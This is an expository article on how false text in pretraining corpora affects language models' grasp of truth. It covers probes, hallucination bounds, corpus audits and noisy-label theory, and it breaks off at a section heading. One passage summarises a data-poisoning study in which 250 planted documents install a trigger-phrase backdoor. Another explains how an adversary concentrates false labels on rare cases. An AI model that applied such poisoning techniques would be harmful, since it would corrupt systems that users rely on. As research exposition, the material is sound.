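# How Much Falsehood a Pretraining Corpus Can Contain Before a Language Model Loses Track of the Truth

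## What the question means and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a collection of web pages, books, papers and code that can run to trillions of words. During this training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Nobody labels the passages as true or false. The corpus includes encyclopedia entries, outdated textbooks, jokes and conspiracy forums, and training rewards the model as much for correctly predicting a false sentence as a true one.

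Models trained like this still answer many factual questions correctly, and researchers have found that the internal states of many models differ systematically between true and false statements. The question is how much falsehood the corpus can contain before that stops. A single percentage would be of limited use as an answer, because it would depend on what we count, whether the errors agree with each other, and which of the model's abilities we test.

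### Why a perfect fit copies the corpus

Training reduces the log loss, also called cross-entropy. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

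Suppose a question occurs many times in the corpus, with the right answer after it in 70% of cases and one particular wrong answer in the other 30%. If the model gives the wrong answer probability q and the right one 1 − q, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln(1 − q) − 0.3 ln q

The slope of this curve is 0.7/(1 − q) − 0.3/q, which is zero only at q = 0.3, where the loss is 0.61. A model that assigned 99% probability to the truth and 1% to the error would have a loss of 1.39, because its loss on each false passage would be 4.6.

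The same holds for any number of answers. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) proves this by showing that the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corpus's distribution of continuations and the model's. This divergence measures the mismatch between the two distributions, is never negative, and is zero only when they agree. A lemma in *LLM Biases* (2026) derives the same result from counts. The best probability to assign a continuation in a given context is the number of times it followed that context divided by the number of times the context occurred. This behaviour, called frequency matching, involves no preference for the true answer.

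A model that gives wrong answers a combined probability of 30%, or even 49%, still answers correctly under greedy decoding, where it always outputs its likeliest answer. If the software instead draws answers at random according to their probabilities, the model with 30% on wrong answers is wrong three times in ten. Greedy decoding produces a false answer only when a single wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

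Real models only approximate this optimum. A prefix such as "The United", the example in *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024), recurs throughout a corpus, so a model can learn how often each continuation follows it almost directly. Most longer passages occur once, so the model has to pool evidence across phrasings and topics, which can push its probability for a given fact above or below the local frequency. Frequency matching is therefore a null hypothesis against which to test whether a model has any preference for truth.

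It is also a hypothesis about base models, which have had only pretraining. A base model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence, and training should make such an easy correction. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) develops that argument and tests it on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models' confidence matched their accuracy when they gave short answers. Instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning broke the match, and so did letting the model reason at length before answering, so the frequencies in the corpus are a poor guide to a finished chatbot's confidence.

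### A share of what?

The corpus false share is the fraction of the whole corpus that is false. It needs a unit, since one false sentence in a long document can count as one false document, one false statement or a dozen false tokens. The local false share is the fraction of the passages about a particular fact that state it falsely. The dose is the number of those false passages.

Take a corpus of a trillion tokens and add 250 false passages about one fact. At 1,680 tokens each they come to 420,000 tokens.

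| True passages about the fact | Dose | Corpus false share added (tokens) | Local false share (passages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 250 | 0.00004% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 250 | 0.00004% | 71% |

The corpus is as clean as before by any ordinary standard. A model that matches the frequencies in its training data would assign the false version a probability of 2.4% if the fact is well known and 71% if it is obscure.

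Many facts appear in only a few documents, and language models tend to recall these facts less accurately. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted how many documents in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, supported the answers to standard quiz questions, and sorted the questions into bands from 1–5 documents up to 51 or more. The small language model nanochat was more than twice as accurate on the most frequent band as on the rarest. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the open model OLMo recalled it correctly after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training. Rare facts have a second disadvantage, because the same number of false documents makes up a larger share of the text about them.

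If models only matched the frequencies in their training data, dose would matter only through the local share. Dose needs a separate term because of experiments like the one in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). In that experiment, 250 documents had much the same effect at 0.0035% of a small model's training tokens as at 0.00016% of a large one's. The documents taught the model to emit gibberish after a trigger phrase. They did not contradict a fact that thousands of other pages supported, so the result does not carry over directly to false statements about well-known things.

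### Errors that scatter, agree or cluster

Random errors vary unpredictably from one instance to the next. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, built a corpus with random errors by replacing each name in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs with a random name of the same type, so that "France" might become "Japan" in one paragraph and "Brazil" in the next. Coherent errors all follow from one wrong rule or story. For a second corpus, Krestnikov changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Applying a false rule of arithmetic to every problem of a type also produces coherent errors.

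Whether the false passages agree with each other can decide the answer by itself. In the earlier example of the obscure fact, there are 100 true passages and 250 false ones, so the local false share is 71% whether or not the false ones agree. If all 250 give the same false answer, it has 71% of the probability and the truth has 29%, so greedy decoding returns the falsehood. If each gives a different wrong answer, each of those answers gets about 0.3%. Greedy decoding then returns the truth, which still has only 29% but is a hundred times likelier than any other answer.

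A model that only matches the frequencies in its training text can appear to favour the truth. Krestnikov points out that if half the passages are correct and the other half are split evenly among N wrong answers, such a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/N. Much of the literature compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, and the correct answer is then more probable in every comparison whenever N is two or more. The fair test is to add up the probabilities of all the wrong answers and check whether the correct answer's probability exceeds its share of the training text.

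Clustered errors tend to occur in the same documents or come from the same sources. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than the average page to add that the Earth is flat. Ordinary journalism shows a weaker version of this pattern. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a set of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that learns this pattern can use one sentence to predict how reliable the next will be.

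Clustering describes where errors occur in a corpus, and coherence describes how the wrong answers relate to each other. A corpus can have either without the other. A badly scanned almanac has wrong digits all over the page but no rule behind them, so its errors are clustered but random. A popular misconception repeated in otherwise sound articles is coherent but hardly clustered. Errors on a conspiracy site are usually both clustered and coherent.

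### The answer, the probability and the internal state

Measuring the probability a model gives the true answer to a question detects a lot of harm that grading its answers misses. In the 70/30 example, that probability drops from near 1 to 0.7, but the greedy answer stays the same, so a study that grades only answers would report no harm.

Another test examines a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a statement. A researcher records the activations for many statements already known to be true or false and trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the two apart. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the statement as true or false based on the total. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and if true and false statements separate along it, that direction is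 called a truth direction.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical method. It takes the activations at each statement's last token, subtracts their mean, fits a logistic regression to 70% of the statements and tests it on the remaining 30%. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares several methods, including a cruder one that subtracts the average activation over false statements from the average over true ones and uses the difference as the direction.

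A probe might detect a statement's wording rather than its truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this for the probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. The probes were trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish–English translation. They were 96% and 99% accurate on two sizes of Llama 2, while a classifier given only the words was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Probes don't always transfer this well. In the smaller model, a probe trained on "larger than" statements was only 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements, which means its direction was nearly reversed.

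Researchers label statements as true or false according to facts about the world, but the model has seen only text. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the notion of truth that models encode as consistency with the majority of training examples. For most facts, the majority is also correct. But if 71% of the statements about an obscure fact are false and repeat the same error, the majority is wrong. A probe could then find a perfectly clean separation between what the model encodes as true and false, with that fact on the wrong side.

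A model's answer, the probability it gives the truth, and its internal separation of true from false can each degrade while the others hold. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a 600-million-parameter model 1,200 conclusions, half of which followed from their premises, and asked whether each one did. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But when the conclusions were ranked by the strength of its leaning towards "yes" in the output probabilities, a valid conclusion ranked above an invalid one 89% of the time. A linear probe raised that to 96%. The model favoured "yes" so strongly overall that the difference in probabilities never changed its answer. Shifting the cut-off between yes and no by one fitted number raised accuracy to 81%.

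For recalled facts the gap may be wider. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 questions to three open models and measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. A linear classifier on the internal states did so 40% more often on average than the best score from output probabilities, though the advantage was only 14% for Llama, compared with 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Villuri and colleagues doubt that a probe is needed to find much of this hidden knowledge. On their logic task, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities shrank from 0.076 to 0.008, on a scale that runs to 1, as the model grew to 8 billion parameters. The two groups may both be right, because judging a conclusion from its premises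 is a different task from recalling who manufactured something. A model that has begun to give false answers has not necessarily lost the ability to distinguish them from true ones.

### Clean text as the baseline

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model fitted to error-free text should still generate falsehoods, so not every false answer can be attributed to errors in the corpus.

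Their argument turns generation into classification. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Any language model can then act as a classifier: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous statements. Test that classifier on an equal mix of valid text and random errors, and the following holds:

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − |V|/|E| − δ

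For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and their share of the real text. Training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down. With both terms small, the bound depends mainly on the misclassification rate. No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so if the corpus omits the date, no classifier can distinguish it from the other 364, and the inequality implies that the model will generate false dates.

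This implies a rough lower bound on the error rate for such arbitrary facts, which should be at least the fraction of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, adds a contrast with country capitals, which recur constantly and which models rarely get wrong. The bound would not apply to a perfect predictor trained on unlimited clean text, or to a model that replied "I don't know" to everything, though the second model would fit the corpus very badly.

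Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, observed this in a very simple setting. They took models that predict each item from the one before it and trained them on lists of film facts, all of them true. As the share of facts appearing only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%.

False text in the corpus adds to these errors. Kalai and colleagues list it as a further cause, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", but don't treat it formally, so how much it adds has to be measured by experiment. This requires a comparison with a model of the same size trained on clean text. If the clean model gets 20% of birthdays wrong and the model trained on a corrupted corpus gets 25% wrong, the corruption accounts for five percentage points. The experimenter also has to decide whether to keep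 the true passages. Adding 250 false passages to 100 true ones changes only the amount of false text, whereas replacing true passages with false ones also leaves the model less to learn the fact from, so some of the damage would have occurred if the true passages had simply been deleted.

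## How much falsehood real training corpora contain

Researchers who plant errors in a training corpus don't know how many it already contained. Few people have tried to count the errors in the corpora used to train real models. The most careful count covers Wikipedia, which developers widely use as training text and as a source of correct answers when testing models.

### Contradictions in Wikipedia

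Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for statements in the English Wikipedia that conflict with others in it, so they didn't need an outside authority on every subject. Their system, CLAIRE, uses a language model to search the encyclopedia for passages relevant to a statement, distinguish people and places with similar names, and score how likely the statement is to conflict with the evidence. A person then decides whether the conflict is real.

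They drew 700 atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information, at random from a copy of Wikipedia dated November 1, 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and a manual check confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The margin of error at 99% confidence is

2.576 × √(0.033 × 0.967 / 700) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

The range is therefore 1.6% to 5.0%. For the whole encyclopedia, that comes to between 38 million and 122 million facts that contradict something else in it.

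Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions, but the share of false statements could be below 3.3%. When two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, though the sampled one may be true. If every contradiction paired one true statement with one false one, only about half of the 23 facts would be false, or 1.6% of the sample. The method also misses every error that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts. These errors are probably most common on obscure subjects, where few other passages exist to expose a mistake or outweigh it in training.

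The contradictions are mostly small slips. In a larger collection of 331 confirmed cases from Wikipedia's more important articles, 55% involved numbers, and 23% were off by one unit, often in a date. Another 17.5% were logical contradictions, and 11% came from different definitions of a term, in which case both statements may be true. A wrong birth year in one article does not make the same wrong year more likely in another, so most of these mistakes look more like random errors than coherent ones.

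The variation by subject is harder to interpret. Semnani and colleagues report rates of 17.7% for history, 16.9% for everyday life, 14.3% for society and social sciences, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. These cannot all be rates of confirmed contradiction, because all are above the overall rate of 3.3%. The paper's appendix describes the underlying claims as "potentially inconsistent", but the 44 flagged facts make up only 6.3% of the sample, which is still lower than four of the five rates. The ranking may still be informative, though splitting 700 facts among many subjects leaves few in each.

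The same method found contradictions in two datasets built from Wikipedia. AmbigQA is a set of questions that are each supposed to have only one answer, and 4.0% of its examples contradict something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. FEVEROUS is a set of claims that annotators labeled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia, and other passages contradict 7.3% of the claims labeled "supported". One of these claims concerns the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515. A table in another article dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A researcher who grades a model against answers like these will sometimes mark a correct answer wrong.

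### Errors that newspapers correct

Professionally edited text still contains factual errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) analyzes 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 121 fixed a wrong word, 79 a wrong number, 30 a longer phrase and four a grammatical error. Reporters had written "sales" instead of "operating profit", "two tons" instead of "20 thousand tons" and "per barrel" instead of "per gallon". In 23 cases they had used the wrong Japanese characters with the same pronunciation, often in someone's name.

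The collection shows what kinds of errors get past editors, but it cannot give an error rate without the number of articles Nikkei published over the four years and the number of errors that nobody noticed or corrected. An isolated slip becomes a coherent error only if other writers copy it.

### What audits of web text have counted

Most of the text in a large corpus comes from the open web. FineWeb, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Auditors of such corpora have mostly asked where the text came from and whether it is harmful.

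*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a filtered set of 365 million English documents from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The largest single source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so much of their English text was probably machine-translated. The text of some older patents came from optical character recognition, which also introduces errors. Dodge and colleagues expected the share of machine-generated text to grow but did not measure it for the whole corpus. Even that measurement would not give the share of false text, since both people and machines can produce accurate or inaccurate text.

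Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, came closer to measuring falsehood. They used the language model GPT-4o to classify a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The labels recorded whether a page promoted each of five kinds of harm, discussed it neutrally or did neither. Their "ideological harm" category includes health disinformation and pseudoscience, as well as political radicalization.

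| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Discussing ideological harm neutrally | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Promoting hate or violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Harmful sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The filtered corpora contain less sexual material than Common Crawl but a larger share of pages promoting ideological harm. One likely reason is that filters remove many shopping pages, which leaves proportionally more pages about news and health. Misinformation and bias made up 46% of the harmful ideological content across the three sources. If that proportion holds for FineWeb, they make up roughly 0.3% of its pages. The real share may be higher, because the classifier found only 57% of the pages promoting ideological harm in a hand-labeled test set.

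Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not measure the share of false statements in a corpus. A page promoting an extremist movement can be mostly true, and a harmless page about a football club can contain wrong dates.

The percentages also depend heavily on definitions. Luccioni and Viviano estimated in 2021 that 2–6% of Common Crawl pages contain hate speech (cited in Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, 2025). That is at least ten times the 0.2% that Mendu and colleagues found to promote hate or violence. Luccioni and Viviano relied partly on keywords, which also match pages that report or condemn hate speech.

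Altemir Marinas and colleagues built a search index instead of a classifier. They indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, as well as English educational pages, and searched for slurs, obscenities and phrases associated with misinformation. The results show that counting phrases is a poor way to measure falsehood. Among the top five English matches for the exact phrase "vaccines cause autism", one page asserted the claim, one rejected it, and three reported on court cases about it.

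One of those court reports was an Associated Press story that appeared on Infowars, a site known for conspiracy theories. An audit that labeled every page from an unreliable outlet as false would have counted the story as misinformation. Lists of such outlets exist, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found 15 misinformation sites among the 10,000 most popular websites. But a site's popularity does not determine how much of its text a corpus contains.

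The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of propaganda sites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a figure cited by Altemir Marinas and colleagues. Essential-Web, a filtered collection of web pages, contains 23.6 billion documents. If all of the Pravda articles were in a corpus of that size, they would make up 0.015% of its documents. Their share of the documents on the narrow set of subjects the network covers could be far larger.

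### Having a language model count the errors

Classifying billions of documents is now feasible. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, used a model with half a billion parameters to label every document in their collection. One label is a grade for "technical correctness", from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct". Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, released more than three billion sets of document labels covering 18 properties.

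The correctness grade doesn't measure truth alone, because a document can lose marks for omissions or incomplete explanations as well as for errors, and the top grade also requires "mastery of material". Hojel and colleagues checked the grades against those of larger language models. They also asked six people to label 1,150 documents for four properties, but technical correctness was not one of them.

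Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, had a model count errors directly. They worked with ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token corpus that Nvidia selected from Common Crawl, and gave 4.48 million of its 553 million documents to Gemini-3-Flash. The instructions told the model to:

- list only verifiable claims, such as dates, numbers, names, events and attributions, and only when confident that they are wrong
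- leave out opinions, matters of style, vague generalizations and faulty reasoning from correct facts
- leave out statements that were once true, unless they are clearly wrong today
- quote each error and explain in a sentence why it is wrong

When in doubt, the model was to list nothing, because "false positives are worse than false negatives".

Seventy-two percent of the documents had no flagged errors, and the average across all documents was 0.35. The other 28% therefore averaged about 1.25 each. The documents averaged 636 tokens, so there was about one flagged error per 1,800 tokens.

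In the sample, 28% of documents contain at least one flagged error. The share of statements flagged as errors must be much lower, but Meng and colleagues did not count statements. At an average of 0.35 errors per document, the share is 1.75% if the average document makes 20 checkable statements. If it makes 100, roughly the density Semnani and colleagues found when they split Wikipedia passages into atomic facts, the share is 0.35%.

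Nobody knows how accurate the count is. Meng and colleagues report no human check of the flagged errors, and many may be false alarms, since a manual check in the Wikipedia audit confirmed only 23 of CLAIRE's 44 flags. Missed errors are probably common too. Iwamoto and colleagues inserted realistic mistakes into Nikkei articles and asked language models to find the wrong words. GPT-5.4 scored 52% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

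Using language models as fact-checkers is also circular, because they were trained on corpora much like the ones they are checking. If most of the text about a subject repeats the same mistake, the checker may have learned it too and so may not flag it. A count made this way is therefore likely to miss coherent errors more often than random ones.

Developers have little incentive to improve it. Meng and colleagues wanted to use their counts of factual errors, reasoning errors and reasoning steps to choose training text, and tested this by training small models on the selected documents. Models trained on randomly selected documents needed 0.9518 bits per byte to predict unseen text, where lower is better. Selecting documents by the counts reduced this to 0.9502, but selecting only by length and variety of wording reached 0.9504 with far less computation. The small difference is unsurprising,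 because the unseen text also came from ClimbMix and presumably contained errors at a similar rate.

### Why a figure for a whole corpus is hard to get

The ClimbMix count comes closest to estimating how much falsehood a whole corpus contains. Published figures for the share of false statements in a corpus are hard to find, partly because it is unclear what should count as a false statement.

An auditor can leave out opinions, but approximate statements are harder to judge. One Wikipedia article gives the 5-cent New York subway fare of 1904 as $2 in 2023 money, while another gives $1.70. Semnani and colleagues did not count this as a contradiction because the first figure might be rounded.

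Other statements have become false since they were written. A 2008 web page that calls Taipei 101 the world's tallest building was correct at the time, but a model trained on it today may learn something false. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) adds a "timeliness" label to the Essential-Web categories to record how long a document's information is likely to stay useful. The label could help an auditor find pages that may be out of date, but not identify which of their statements are no longer true.

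Fiction and quotation raise a different problem, because their words may be false without anyone asserting them. A novel can give a king to a country that never had one. A page about why some people think the Earth is flat has to state the belief to explain it, and CLAIRE sometimes flagged a difference between two people's beliefs as a contradiction between facts. Meng and colleagues gave their model no rule for either case. It would be wrong to leave out every such passage, since the model still trains on the words, but also wrong to count them all as false, because the surrounding text often shows the reader, and perhaps the model, that they shouldn't be believed.

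Once an auditor has settled on a definition, the size of the corpus is not much of an obstacle. The number of statements to check depends mainly on the precision required:

n = z² p(1 − p) / E²

Here p is the expected false share, E is the margin of error and z is 2.576 for 99% confidence. Semnani and colleagues used this formula with a margin of five points and p = 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample, which gives 664 statements. Low rates require a finer margin. Measuring a false share of about 0.1% to within 0.05 points would require checking about 26,500 statements. Annotators for the Wikipedia project took 6.5 minutes per fact with the evidence already collected for them, so this would take around 2,900 hours. The statements should also come from different documents, because false statements tend to cluster and additional statements from the same page therefore reveal less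 about the whole corpus.

Even a precise corpus false share would reveal almost nothing about the local false share of a particular fact. Suppose 100 of ClimbMix's 553 million documents mention an obscure fact. Only about one in 200 random samples of 26,500 documents would include any of them. To measure the local share, an auditor has to search for passages about the fact. Researchers who audited the medical content of The Pile, another open corpus, avoided this work by counting how often medical terms appeared in its unvetted parts. A search index can retrieve the passages within seconds, but someone still has to read each one to determine whether it states the fact correctly, misstates it or only quotes the error.

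## Image classifiers trained on mostly wrong labels

Nobody knows the local false share for most facts in a real corpus, so researchers studying how much error a model can tolerate have to set the share themselves. They did this with classifiers long before they did it with language models. A classifier learns from labeled examples to assign each new example, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Here the false share is the fraction of training labels that are wrong.

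### Random mistakes with two classes

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a customs official learning to recognize smugglers by sight. The official searches every traveler during training and looks for a rule that predicts the results from visible traits. Each search has the same probability η of giving the wrong result, independently of the others.

The official should choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest search results. The correct rule disagrees only when a search was wrong, so its disagreement rate is η. A rule that misjudges a fraction d of travelers disagrees when it is wrong and the search was right, or the reverse:

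d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

If η is below 1/2, the second term is positive, so the correct rule has the lowest expected disagreement. If η is 1/2, the labels carry no information about the correct rule, so more data does not help.

The correct rule gets harder to pick out as η approaches 1/2. The gap between the two rules is d(1 − 2η), and the random variation in a sample of m examples shrinks as 1/√m, so the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)².

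| Wrong labels (η) | Disagreement of the correct rule | Disagreement of a rule that misjudges 10% | Examples needed, relative to η = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 1.6 times |
| 0.4 | 40% | 42% | 25 times |
| 0.49 | 49% | 49.2% | 2,500 times |

The official doesn't have to know η in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate among all the rules is an estimate of it. But finding the rule with that rate can take an infeasible amount of computation, even when the rules are simple.

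The result depends on every example having the same chance of a wrong label. Angluin and Laird give a small case where it fails. Suppose one kind of example makes up 10% of the data and has 60% of its labels wrong, while the rest of the data has 48% wrong. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, which is less than half and would be tolerable if the errors were spread evenly. But because most labels for the rarer kind are wrong, a rule that gets that kind wrong disagrees with only 47.2% of all labels, while the correct rule disagrees with 49.2%. The learner therefore chooses the wrong rule, and more data only makes that choice more certain.

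### More classes leave more room for random error

With K classes, suppose a label is wrong with probability η and the errors fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong classes. The right label then has frequency 1 − η and each wrong one η/(K − 1). The right label is the most common when

1 − η > η/(K − 1), which means η < (K − 1)/K

The limit on the share of wrong labels is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Liu and Jin, 2026) reaches the same limit by measuring how much information the labels carry. By its formula, when half the labels are wrong, the labels lose all their information with two classes, 78% of it with ten and 60% with a thousand.

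A question with many possible wrong answers, such as someone's year of birth, can therefore tolerate more random error than a yes-or-no question. If all the errors fall on one wrong class, the limit is 50% again, however many classes there are.

Staying below the limit keeps the right label on top, but it doesn't restore the classifier's confidence. With two classes and 40% of labels wrong, ordinary training pushes the probability of the right label towards 60%, as frequency matching predicts. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to undo this when the error rates are known. If both classes have the same error rate, the corrected loss is

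[(1 − η) × loss on the observed label − η × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2η)

At η = 0.4, the formula gives three times the loss on the observed label minus twice the loss on the opposite label. Call the loss on the true label a and the loss on the false label b. In 60% of cases the observed label is true and the formula gives 3a − 2b. In the other 40% it is false and the formula gives 3b − 2a. The weighted average is a, the same as with clean labels.

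The method also works when the two classes have different error rates. Natarajan and colleagues report over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of its labels corrupted. The correction gets more erratic as η approaches 1/2 because its multipliers grow. At η = 0.49 they are 25.5 and 24.5, so a few unlucky examples can outweigh the rest. Applying the correction to a pretraining corpus would require an error rate for each fact, which no audit has supplied.

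### Errors chosen to do harm

Random errors fall on examples without regard to what they contain. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered an adversary who knows the correct rule and can substitute any example with any label. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε unless the share of corrupted examples is below

ε/(1 + ε)

The learner can get 99% of cases right only if fewer than about 1% of its examples are corrupted. If the errors were random and there were two classes, the limit would be 50%.

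The proof uses two rules that agree about common cases but disagree about two rare ones, u and w. The first rule accepts u and rejects w, and the second does the opposite. Let β be the share of corrupted examples. If the first rule is correct, genuine examples of u make up (1 − β)ε of the examples labeled "accept", and the adversary adds false examples of w until they make up a share β. If the second rule is correct, the roles of u and w are swapped. The two shares are equal when β = ε/(1 + ε), so the learner receives the same data in both situations and can only guess which rule is right.

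At that point half of the labels for u are false, even though only about 1% of all labels are. The adversary succeeds by concentrating the false labels on the rare cases and leaving the common ones alone. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) calls it well known that many efficient algorithms can reach high accuracy under random noise at any rate bounded away from 1/2, while in several adversarial models the noise rate is essentially the lowest error a learner can achieve.

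Few errors in a corpus come from such an adversary, so the bound describes the worst case. But ordinary errors can also cluster in rare subjects, where they do the same damage.

### A hundred random labels for every clean one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how close neural networks could get to the limit for random errors. They kept every correctly labeled image and added copies with labels drawn at random from all the classes, so some of the random labels were right by chance. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). They measured accuracy on correctly labeled images not used in training.

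| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Frequency of the right label | Frequency of each wrong label | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (right class among the top five guesses) |

Of every 101 labels in the MNIST test, an average of 11 gave the right digit and 10 gave each of the nine wrong digits. That made 89% of the labels false, just under the 90% limit for ten classes. The best network was a four-layer convolutional network, a design suited to images. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40% accuracy on the same data.

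The 91% is the accuracy of the network's top guess. A network whose probabilities exactly matched the label frequencies would get every image right by that measure, but it would get about nine in ten wrong if it drew its answers at random from those probabilities.

Liu and Jin's experiments show the effect this difference can have. They trained a classifier and an image generator on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. The classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The generator draws a picture of a requested class, and the share of its pictures that matched the request fell from 94% to 41%. Liu and Jin attribute the generator's weakness to how little information a class label gives it about the picture. But frequency matching explains much of the drop. A generator that copied its training data would draw the wrong class half the time, because half of the pictures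 under each label were of something else.

Rolnick and colleagues also varied where the mislabeled images came from. When they added photographs from a similar collection, CIFAR-100, and gave them random CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabeled CIFAR-10 images. Adding images of static with random labels did not measurably lower accuracy. Bad labels did less damage on images unlike the ones in the test, even though the share of bad labels was the same in each case.

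### How many clean labels a network needs

Rolnick and colleagues kept every correctly labeled example as they added wrong labels, so they could separate the harm of the added labels from the harm of losing correct ones. They concluded that losing correct labels was worse. At each noise level, training failed below a critical number of correct labels, and above that number more data helped little. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

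These numbers come close to what Angluin and Laird's formula suggests. With two classes and α random labels per clean one, 1 − 2η equals 1/(1 + α), so the total number of examples should grow as (1 + α)². Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should multiply the total by (51/11)², or about 21. The actual total, including random labels, rose 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000. The close agreement is partly luck, because MNIST has ten classes and the theory covers a learner that compares a list of rules. The number of clean labels grows much more slowly than the total, only slightly faster than α.

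Networks can learn from mostly wrong labels because each training step averages the adjustments from a batch of examples. The adjustments from random labels point in different directions and mostly cancel out, while those from correct labels add up. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches, which should cancel more of the noise, improved accuracy. To imitate an infinitely large batch, they trained on clean labels with a loss function that included the average effect of the random ones. Accuracy then stopped falling as α increased, because the noise made the correct adjustment smaller without changing its direction.

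Liu and Jin's classifiers also lost less accuracy on a larger dataset. With half the labels wrong and the amount of training fixed, the accuracy of a classifier trained on all of ImageNet fell from 73.8% to 71.1%. On a ten-class subset, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 50.8%, even though Liu and Jin trained longer to keep the amount of correct data constant. They attribute the difference to the full dataset's larger volume of clean data. But the full dataset also has a hundred times as many classes, which makes each particular wrong label much rarer, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

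### When the wrong labels agree

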